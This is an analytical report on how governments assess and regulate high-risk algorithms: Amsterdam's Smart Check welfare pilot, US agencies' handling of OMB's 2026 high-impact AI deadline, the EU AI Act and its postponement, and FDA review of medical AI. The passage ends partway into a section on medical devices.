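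According to the city's overview, the alderman stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot of this size could have provided certainty, and the caseworkers' process could not have met that standard either. The city's Court of Audit had raised the issue only weeks before. In its reply to the auditors, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (City of Amsterdam, 2023), the city executive agreed to discuss with the council how far it could rule out bias, and to have high-risk algorithms submitted to it for approval. If the city had decided before the pilot how much residual risk it would accept, the team would have known what result it needed, and the alderman would have had a clearer reason to stop or continue.

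### Did the assessment work?

The city did nearly everything that guidance on responsible AI recommends, and its data protection officer, a privacy commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The model then wrongly flagged the groups nobody had worried about. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats people more equally than staff do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The critics did better at naming a kind of harm, but they were less able to say who would suffer it, and they didn't predict the reversal either. The Participation Council feared discrimination through variables such as age, and de Zwart feared hidden bias against smaller groups.

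The case that assessment worked is stronger, if the pilot counts as part of the assessment. The city said in advance what it would measure, measured it, and stopped after about 1,600 applications. It estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The people who wanted to continue did not make the final decision, whereas a Canadian department usually makes the final decision about its own system.

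A pilot on real applicants is already a use of the system. Some people in Amsterdam were investigated because of a model that the city then abandoned. The city could have run a longer trial in which the model scored new applications and caseworkers decided without seeing the scores. That would have exposed the excess flags, and perhaps the reversed bias, without harming anybody. The city had run a similar test on the first model in 2022, so its move to live use after reweighting looks hasty.

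De Zwart asked a more basic question, which no pilot could have answered: why did the city build an algorithm to find people who might be getting too much welfare, instead of one to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply? Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and gives lawyers, officials and judges arguments for challenging governments' use of risk profiling in high-risk fields.

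### Rotterdam, and the process Amsterdam went back to

Rotterdam used a welfare fraud model from 2017 to 2021 without a trial of this kind. The model scored recipients on 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance, and the city referred those in the top 10% for investigation. Lighthouse Reports found a script in the code for testing whether some groups were over-represented among those referred, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. Later internal tests did find bias, and Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after changing the variables four times. About half the cases in its training data were labelled as fraud, against 21% in a random sample, a flaw that Amsterdam's data shared. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, criticised the city for not checking whether its algorithms did better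 than older methods. Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have found the bias before launch by reading the list of inputs, which is plausible because the model scored people on their Dutch. Amsterdam had already removed the obvious inputs, so officials there would have learned much less from reading its list.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780*, a 2024 letter to the council, contains Groot Wassink's announcement of a trial that would add randomly chosen checks to those that staff make on suspicion. Unlike the caseworkers' own selections or Smart Check's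 flags, random checks can show how many faulty applications staff miss, and in which groups.

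## The US government's 2026 deadline for high-impact AI

The US government set its agencies a deadline, whereas Canada's directive mostly leaves a department to decide when its system is ready. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Most of it urged agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also gave them a year to assess and safeguard their most consequential AI systems and told them to stop using any that fell short. OMB had also asked agencies for risk assessments in the 1980s, with little result.

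### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights or privacy; access to housing, jobs, credit or similar programmes; access to critical government services; health or safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets.

OMB also lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding on requests for public housing, so a federal version of the housing office's ranking program would be presumed high-impact.

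To overturn the presumption that a use is high-impact, an agency official writes to the agency's chief AI officer explaining why the use does not meet the definition. OMB sees that explanation only if it asks. Under the main text of OMB's guidance, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But a footnote says that AI can feed into a decision in one of the listed areas without being high-impact, because its output may not "actually" be a principal basis for the decision. Agencies that wanted to drop the label have mostly used the footnote's reasoning.

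### What agencies had to do

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce the risks, by querying the system from outside if the vendor keeps the code |
| Impact assessment | Complete one in writing before use, and update it |
| Monitoring | Test and review the system in use, to catch changes in it or in its setting |
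| Training | Teach operators to interpret that system's output |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, add a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a prompt human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The impact assessment must compare the system's expected benefit with the agency's existing process. It also covers the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the dates for reassessment. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system sends comments to an official, who signs to accept the remaining risk. This is a weak form of independent review because the reviewer answers to the agency that wants the system.

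Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this and to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The practices do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

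OMB kept the provisions on testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training and waivers from the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10. It also kept the list of uses presumed to be covered and a cut-off date for systems that fell short. According to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), OMB dropped the duty to give the public plain-language notice and the right to opt out, merged two risk labels into one, and added the exemption for pilots.

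### How many uses got the label

Agencies list their AI uses in public inventories every year. GAO found most of the early ones incomplete or inaccurate. For 2025, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, 69% more than the year before. Agencies marked 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) under the older labels in 2024. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, according to GovExec (2026). Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

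The share of AI uses classed as high-impact varied widely between agencies. It was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security. Health and Human Services had two among nearly 450 uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Both were still in development, so by its own account the department had no high-impact AI in use that the April deadline could stop.

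NASA reported one high-impact use out of 425 and explained that most of its AI is still in research. Health and Human Services did not answer FedScoop's questions, but its inventory includes reasons for some of its classifications. One tool extracts details about parents from the notices that border officers send when they separate a child from a family. The department called the tool safety-impacting in 2024, but now argues that it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and is not a basis for decisions. That is plausible for a tool that fills in a spreadsheet, but a wrong entry could delay the search for a child's parents.

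A second tool reads reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. The 2024 entry described a system that would also recommend which reports staff should read first. The 2025 entry, under a different title, does not mention this function. The inventory does not show whether the department removed the function or only changed the description. If the department removed it, the prospect of extra duties may have made the system safer, but changing only the description would not have helped the children.

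Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that had the stricter label in 2024, agencies kept it on 175, about 85%, and removed it from 32, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. For more than half of the removals, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label. This does not look like wholesale relabelling, though the matching could not cover uses that agencies had renamed.

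### The deadline arrives

Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs, which gave the fullest answer, had filled in the required safeguard information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also moved four others from deployed to pre-deployment or retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks for this information only about fully deployed uses, so Veterans Affairs did not have to report any safeguards for its roughly 125 other high-impact uses.

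The Labor Department told FedScoop it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA's spokesperson said the agency had also removed such uses and that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails. But NASA's inventory showed that the independent review of that use was unfinished and its monitoring plan was still in progress. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

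Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their systems. The Energy Department had two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but its April inventory no longer labelled either as high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency also removed the label from a records management system. These changes may well be right, since a general office assistant that drafts and summarises text probably should not have had the label. The timing makes it hard to know whether the agencies corrected a mistake or avoided a duty. The Energy Department did not reply to FedScoop.

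The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither replied nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because officials had known the deadline for a year.

### Homeland Security's two inventories

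In January, Homeland Security put the high-impact label on 51 of its AI uses. It left the label off 108 others, and for a further 46 it had overturned OMB's presumption, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). MeriTalk reported that 32 of the 51 were at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

One of them was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records. Agents had used it since May 2025, but by January 2026 ICE had not finished the impact assessment, identified the app's potential impacts or set up an appeal process. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts a case, first reported by 404 Media, in which the app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. In April, after the deadline, FedScoop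 still described the app as in use.

The department posted its update in mid-July. These are the changes that matter most here, from FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026):

| System | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | No longer high-impact; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, a search of visa applicants' data with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | It works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis |
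| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Moved from deployed back to pilot; safeguard answers deleted | None |
| Answer Engine, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration | Newly high-impact | None |
| Hurricane Score (ICE), which rated the risk that a person would abscond | Retired | None reported |
| Résumé screening tool (ICE) | Retired | None reported |

The first row shows the clearest failure. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of each determination with its justification, but the border agency did not publish a reason or the safeguard information it had already collected. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that when the department decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". The licence plate tool had been operational since September 2025, and the department did not explain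 how it became a pilot. The tool's deleted answers had all read "in progress", so the public lost little information, but most of the duties do not apply to pilots.

Some of the revisions reflect well on the department, which generally filled in the missing safeguard sections and updated its inventory mid-year.

### When the label is the decision

An official who keeps the high-impact label on a system must follow seven practices, keep a public record of them, and may have to switch the system off, while removing the label requires a written explanation to a colleague in the same agency. The official who chooses the label therefore decides, in practice, whether anyone has to answer questions that matter to the person in front of the camera, such as how often the app is wrong and how to contest a match. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable exemption for listed uses.

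A waiver would be a more transparent way to avoid the requirements. To grant one, an agency's chief AI officer must make a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year, and cannot delegate the task. FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The example it described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not classify as high-impact. Agencies have little reason to seek a waiver when they can decide that the rule doesn't apply. Homeland Security has since made waivers easier under its own policy. A department directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

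Nobody can recalculate a "principal basis" judgment the way outsiders can recalculate a Canadian score. For example, the Department of Homeland Security says that ELITE, a Palantir tool, is not high-impact because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". According to Hendrix, a user guide obtained by 404 Media describes a map of potential deportation targets with a confidence score for each address. Both descriptions could be accurate, since agents can use address data to choose a neighbourhood to raid.

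The Department of Homeland Security's surveillance towers on the border detect people, vehicles and animals and send alerts to agents. The department argues that the AI "merely alerts". Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that officials cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed agents go. She also argues that people cannot unsee an AI output, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do next. This second argument is too broad, because it would make nearly every search tool high-impact. The point about the towers is much stronger, because a person who reviews only the cases a system selects does not check the selection itself.

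Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be easier, but it would also cover a great many harmless tools, and agencies would fill in assessments for document summarisers. A narrower fix would be to keep the impact assessment for everything on OMB's presumed list, and let the agency argue that the other practices are unnecessary only after completing it.

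Agencies could also measure how much a tool influences decisions. If the housing office's caseworkers gave flats to the program's top ten applicants in 98 rounds out of 100, it would be hard to defend the claim that the program only informs them. But the caseworkers might have judged each case themselves and agreed with the program because it was right, so the office would also need some cases in which they decided without seeing the ranking.

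### The personnel office's advice on hiring

On 27 August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies how it interprets the high-impact test. Its chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious" and often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact (Starr, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*). Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

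*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) classes several uses as generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements and helping officials screen résumés, provided that an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. Under this guidance, human approval alone does not remove the high-impact label, and if officials in practice approve the output without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. These are OPM's own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency must still document its determination.

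This is the best account so far of what "principal basis" might mean, but it also shows why the test is hard to apply before a system is in use. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or about 67 hours in total. If the official still reads everything, the AI saves little of that time, but if the official reads only the summaries, the use should have been labeled high-impact from the start. The agency has to choose the label before anyone knows which will happen, and the regular monitoring that might reveal it is one of the practices the label triggers. Kupor's model wording partly addresses this by committing the agency to reconsider if tests or audits show that the review isn't working, but this helps only if someone carries out those checks.

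In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the guidance generally a positive step. But he worried that a tool could assess and recommend candidates, with a large influence on who gets the job, without being subject to the safeguards. Kupor reminds agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit them from using a tool.

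### What the deadline changed

Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems, Labor and NASA say they dropped others, and ICE retired two. One of ICE's was the Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019 to rate people with pending immigration cases on a scale from one to five. ICE retired the score within months of the deadline, but no official has publicly given the rule as the reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The other, a résumé screener, had gone into use in January while its pre-deployment testing was still under way, which is the situation the rule was written to prevent. Its retirement came amid scrutiny of the agency's rapid hiring, so the deadline may have had little to do with it.

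The effect on paperwork is easier to see. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. By July, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security, two of the three agencies with the most high-impact uses, had filled in most of theirs. But their answers give little detail, because eight of the nine safeguard questions are multiple-choice or tick-box. OMB also does not ask agencies to publish the assessment itself, as Canada does, so the public can learn from a "yes" that an assessment exists but not what it found.

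Two findings about Homeland Security's AI inventory seem to conflict. In February, GAO found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards, in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published by the law and security journal Just Security. Both findings may be correct, because an inventory can have an entry in every required field even when some of those entries are "in progress". In January, ICE had such entries for an app that agents were already pointing at people's faces.

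## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds private firms as well as public bodies. Under the Act, the provider mostly decides whether the duty to assess covers an AI system, whereas in the United States the agency that wants the system decides. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires an assessment by the provider and, in some cases, another by the deployer.

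Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Suppose the housing office is in an EU town and in 2028 buys its ranking program from a company that has just launched it.

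### Is the program high-risk?

AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if the product's safety law requires a check by an outside body. AI sold on its own is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. Annex III also includes programs that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The Act's preamble counts housing assistance among these, so the ranking program is high-risk.

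The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect classification, and a provider cannot avoid a classification by splitting one system into several. The rule on human involvement is stricter than the US approach, where an official's independent review can take a hiring tool out of the high-impact category.

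A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists several ways, including using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If the housing office's staff ranked applicants with an ordinary chatbot instead of a special program, the office would take on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would then have to hand over technical documents and describe known faults, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Most makers will probably include such a ban in their terms, and the office would then have to assess a system it knows almost nothing about.

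### What the provider does before the sale

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The company identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, such as a town giving flats to the ten top-ranked applicants without reading their files. It later adds any risks that appear in data from customers. It reduces the risks first by changing the design, next by adding safeguards, and finally by giving customers information and training. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", a judgement that in practice the company makes itself.

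The company must also test the program before the sale, against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. Amsterdam had not agreed on an acceptable level of bias when it had to decide what to do with its welfare algorithm, and this rule would have forced it to choose one. But because the company makes that choice, it could aim for equal false positive shares, as Amsterdam did, and pass its own test with a program that is more likely to flag an innocent migrant than an innocent citizen.

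Testing for bias often needs sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, that data protection law restricts. The amended Act lets providers use it for this purpose if no other data will do, and if they protect it and delete it afterwards. Deployers may now do so too, in narrower circumstances. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups, objects that this will make sensitive data a normal part of building AI. That is a fair worry, though a provider cannot measure how a system treats a group without recording who belongs to it.

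Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the town uses the program as a reason to dismiss half its caseworkers, the resulting harm to applicants is largely outside the provider's assessment.

### Most providers assess themselves

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For the ranking program this is an internal check, so nobody outside the company needs to see the technical documentation before the sale. The company verifies that its quality management system follows the rules, that the documentation shows compliance, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the program in an EU database.

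Providers may assess their own hiring tools, exam scoring, credit scoring and nearly everything else in Annex III. The exception is biometrics, which covers remote identification, sorting people by physical traits, and emotion recognition. The provider of a biometric system may assess it only if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do the assessment. AI inside a regulated product follows that product's own procedure, which often involves a notified body. The 2026 amendment makes clear that adding AI does not by itself remove a manufacturer's right to choose a procedure without a notified body.

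According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers relied heavily on self-assessment because professional certifiers had experience of product safety but little of the different risks in Annex III. They limited the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase", and the Commission can later extend outside assessment to other listed uses without a new law.

The main check on the housing program comes after the sale, when a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can demand the documents, order changes or have the program recalled. Fines for providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Whether the threat of enforcement deters violations will depend on how often the authorities investigate.

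### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first use, the housing office must assess the program's effect on fundamental rights under Article 27. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider has made, though a provider will seldom know how a particular town means to use the program. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists the six required parts, which might look like this for the office:

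| Article 27 requires | The housing office might write |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Caseworkers use the ranking to choose whom to interview |
| How long and how often | Monthly, for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, especially disabled people and single parents |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Misread medical letters push households down the list |
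| How human oversight will work | A caseworker reads the whole file before any refusal |
| What happens if a risk materialises, including complaints | A named manager suspends the ranking, and staff rescore disputed files by hand |

The duty to assess how an AI system affects people's rights covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so a supermarket chain would not have to assess how a CV-screening tool affects applicants' rights, although a town using the same tool would.

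The office sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority but does not need to wait for approval. As a public body, it must also register its use of the program in a database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. The public can read these entries, except those for police and migration uses.

None of the six parts of the Article 27 assessment requires the deployer to consider whether the office needs the program, whether something simpler would do, or how the ranking compares with the caseworkers' present decisions. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised the first of these questions. Article 27 also does not require anyone to consult the people affected.

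The data protection impact assessment, which an older EU law requires for risky uses of personal data, does cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to that assessment, or copy parts of it, where it already covers an Article 27 duty. EDRi fears that deployers will claim the older assessment covers everything and skip the new one. It argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in data protection assessments, and that some harms come from automation itself rather than personal data. Both concerns are reasonable, but a good data protection assessment would fill the gap about necessity, so the quality of the template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, matters a great deal.

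The penalties are also weaker. The Act's list of offences that carry the €15 million maximum fine includes a deployer's general duties but not Article 27, so the consequences of skipping the assessment depend largely on national law. Countries may also decide how far to fine their own public authorities. However, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities may exceed, while the provider's duties are the same across the Union. The Netherlands could, for example, make the IAMA, its broader human rights questionnaire, compulsory.

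### Once the program is running

The company must have a monitoring plan and must collect and review information about how the program performs for its customers. Lawmakers first intended to set a compulsory template for the plan, but the amendment replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The housing office must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the company about problems. It must also tell applicants that it uses the program, and anyone it rejects because of the ranking can ask for an explanation.

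A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination. The provider must normally report it to the authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. Because the deadline starts only when the provider knows of the breach, a slight bias against single parents will go unreported unless the monitoring plan compares groups.

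The Act covers live pilots, whereas small pilots in US agencies are exempt from most duties. Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real people before launch if the market surveillance authority approves the test plan. The test can last up to six months and be extended once. Participants must normally consent, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. Under these rules, Amsterdam would have had to ask welfare applicants for consent before its model could select them for investigation. Many might have refused, which would have protected them but perhaps made the results less reliable.

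### Declaring a listed system harmless

A provider can avoid nearly all of the high-risk requirements through Article 6(3). According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must do a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

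The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health or finances. The ranking program does this, so its provider can't use the exemption. If another company sold a program that only reads posted medical letters and types the contents into the applicant's file, that would look like a narrow procedural task. But if the program misread one letter in five, some 30 households would still rank too low.

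The company would have to argue that this is not a significant risk, though the article's wording helps somewhat. The general test "shall apply" where any of the four conditions is met, which a provider could take to mean that meeting one condition is enough to show there is no significant risk. An authority must first find the system, but if it disagrees it can then reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

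The Act requires a provider that exempts its own system to write down its reasoning before the sale and register the system in the public database. According to EDRi, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the November 2025 proposal that became the amending law, would have removed the registration requirement. Providers would still have kept their reasoning on file for authorities to request. EDRi objected that authorities would not know whom to ask, since nothing would show which companies had exempted themselves.

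The final law keeps the registration but shortens it. A provider no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds or list the countries where it sells the system. The entry still gives the system's name, its purpose, and which of the four conditions the provider relies on. The European Parliament and Council said the cut would make registration simpler and more proportionate. It can't save providers much work, because they must write the full reasoning anyway and the summary was only a short extract from it. Outsiders lose more than providers save. A tenants' group that found the letter-reading program in the database would see "narrow procedural task" and nothing about misread letters, and could not tell whether its own country's housing offices used the program.

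### The systems that may never have to comply

The amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. Public authorities are treated differently:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed use, first sold on or after 2 December 2027 | At once |
| AI in a regulated product, first sold on or after 2 August 2028 | At once |
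| Older system used by private organisations | Only after a significant design change |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |

The 2030 date is the deadline for bringing public authorities' existing systems into line with the Act. It does not cover new systems, so a town that buys a newly launched program in 2028 has to follow the rules from the start.

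The exemption has no end date for systems sold to private buyers. According to the preamble, it depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the market. A company that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the identical tool in 2035 without a conformity assessment. The exemption also covers deployers, so a bank that uses an older credit-scoring model would not need a fundamental rights impact assessment for it.

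Few AI products stay the same for eight years, which limits the damage. But the amendment does not define how much change is significant, and the rule gives a provider a reason to leave a flawed design alone. If a company rebuilds an older hiring tool because it wrongly rejects women more often than men, the company may have to comply with the whole Act. Retraining on new data could also count as a significant change. A fixed end date for private systems, like the one for public authorities, would have removed most of this incentive.

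### Was the delay justified?

The case for postponing is that standards and guidance for high-risk AI were late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025, a deadline later moved to August 2025. They missed both dates, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The law also gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain how to classify systems, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. The European Parliament and Council added that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and that starting on time would have raised costs sharply.

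A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Without such standards, each company has to decide for itself what counts as an adequate bias test, and the authority may disagree. The people who write the standards therefore decide much of what the Act means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission to make the development of these standards more open.

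EDRi answers that the EU should have supplied the guidance and funded the authorities instead of reopening an untried law. It notes that the delay prolongs the period in which companies can sell unassessed systems for use in welfare, policing and schools, and rewards those that sell early. It also complains that the Commission relied on discussions with industry and made no proper impact assessment of its proposal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act from the opposite side and thinks it demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says that the EU has only gained time.

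The argument for delay is strongest for biometric systems, because without harmonised standards or Commission specifications their providers cannot assess themselves and would all have needed notified bodies at once. The argument is much weaker for the housing program, whose provider can assess itself without any standard, though with some legal uncertainty. Article 27 requires even less, since a town can describe who is affected and how they can complain without waiting for standards. The town's assessment does draw on information that the provider must supply, which is a reason to start both duties together, but lawmakers could have asked the town to begin with what it knew. They postponed the whole block of duties, including the parts that did not depend on standards.

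### Were organisations ready?

Many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, according to a press release from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025). This was the main finding of the agency's report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The 38 interviews, a figure reported in Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*, covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The agency also conducted focus groups and interviews with people whose rights such systems affect.

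With only 38 interviews across five countries and five fields, about one and a half for each combination, the study can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The fieldwork took place in 2024. In *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a presentation of the research, van der Have (2025) notes that the interviews coincided with the Act's adoption and that people were uncertain about it. Some of them may have learned a lot by August 2026.

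Supporters and opponents of the delay can both use the finding. If people do not know how to assess these risks, more time might help them learn, but a missing technical standard is not their main obstacle. FRA finished the work before the Commission proposed the delay and did not address the proposal directly, but it said that simplification should not come "at the expense of fundamental rights".

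### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a level the largest models exceed. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them, assess and reduce risks on a European scale, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. No harmonised standard exists, and European Parliament Research reported in October that the Commission had not yet requested one. Providers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, but this does not give them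 a legal presumption of compliance. Under the code, companies write a safety framework and say who is responsible for risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that companies must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. All four roles can be inside the company, and the Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release.

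## Medical AI: approval before sale and recalls afterwards

Medical devices get more outside review than most high-risk AI systems, whose providers will approve their own products under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, a company must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a device that carries any real risk, including software that does a device's job. The company designs and pays for the tests, but an official who gains nothing from the sale reviews the results and can refuse. The EU also has outside bodies check many medical devices, though it has postponed the AI Act's extra duties for these devices until August 2028.

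By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). About three quarters are for radiology. A typical entry is a program that marks possible tumours on a scan for a radiologist to check.

### Three routes to market

The FDA lists AI devices that came to market by one of these routes:

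| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
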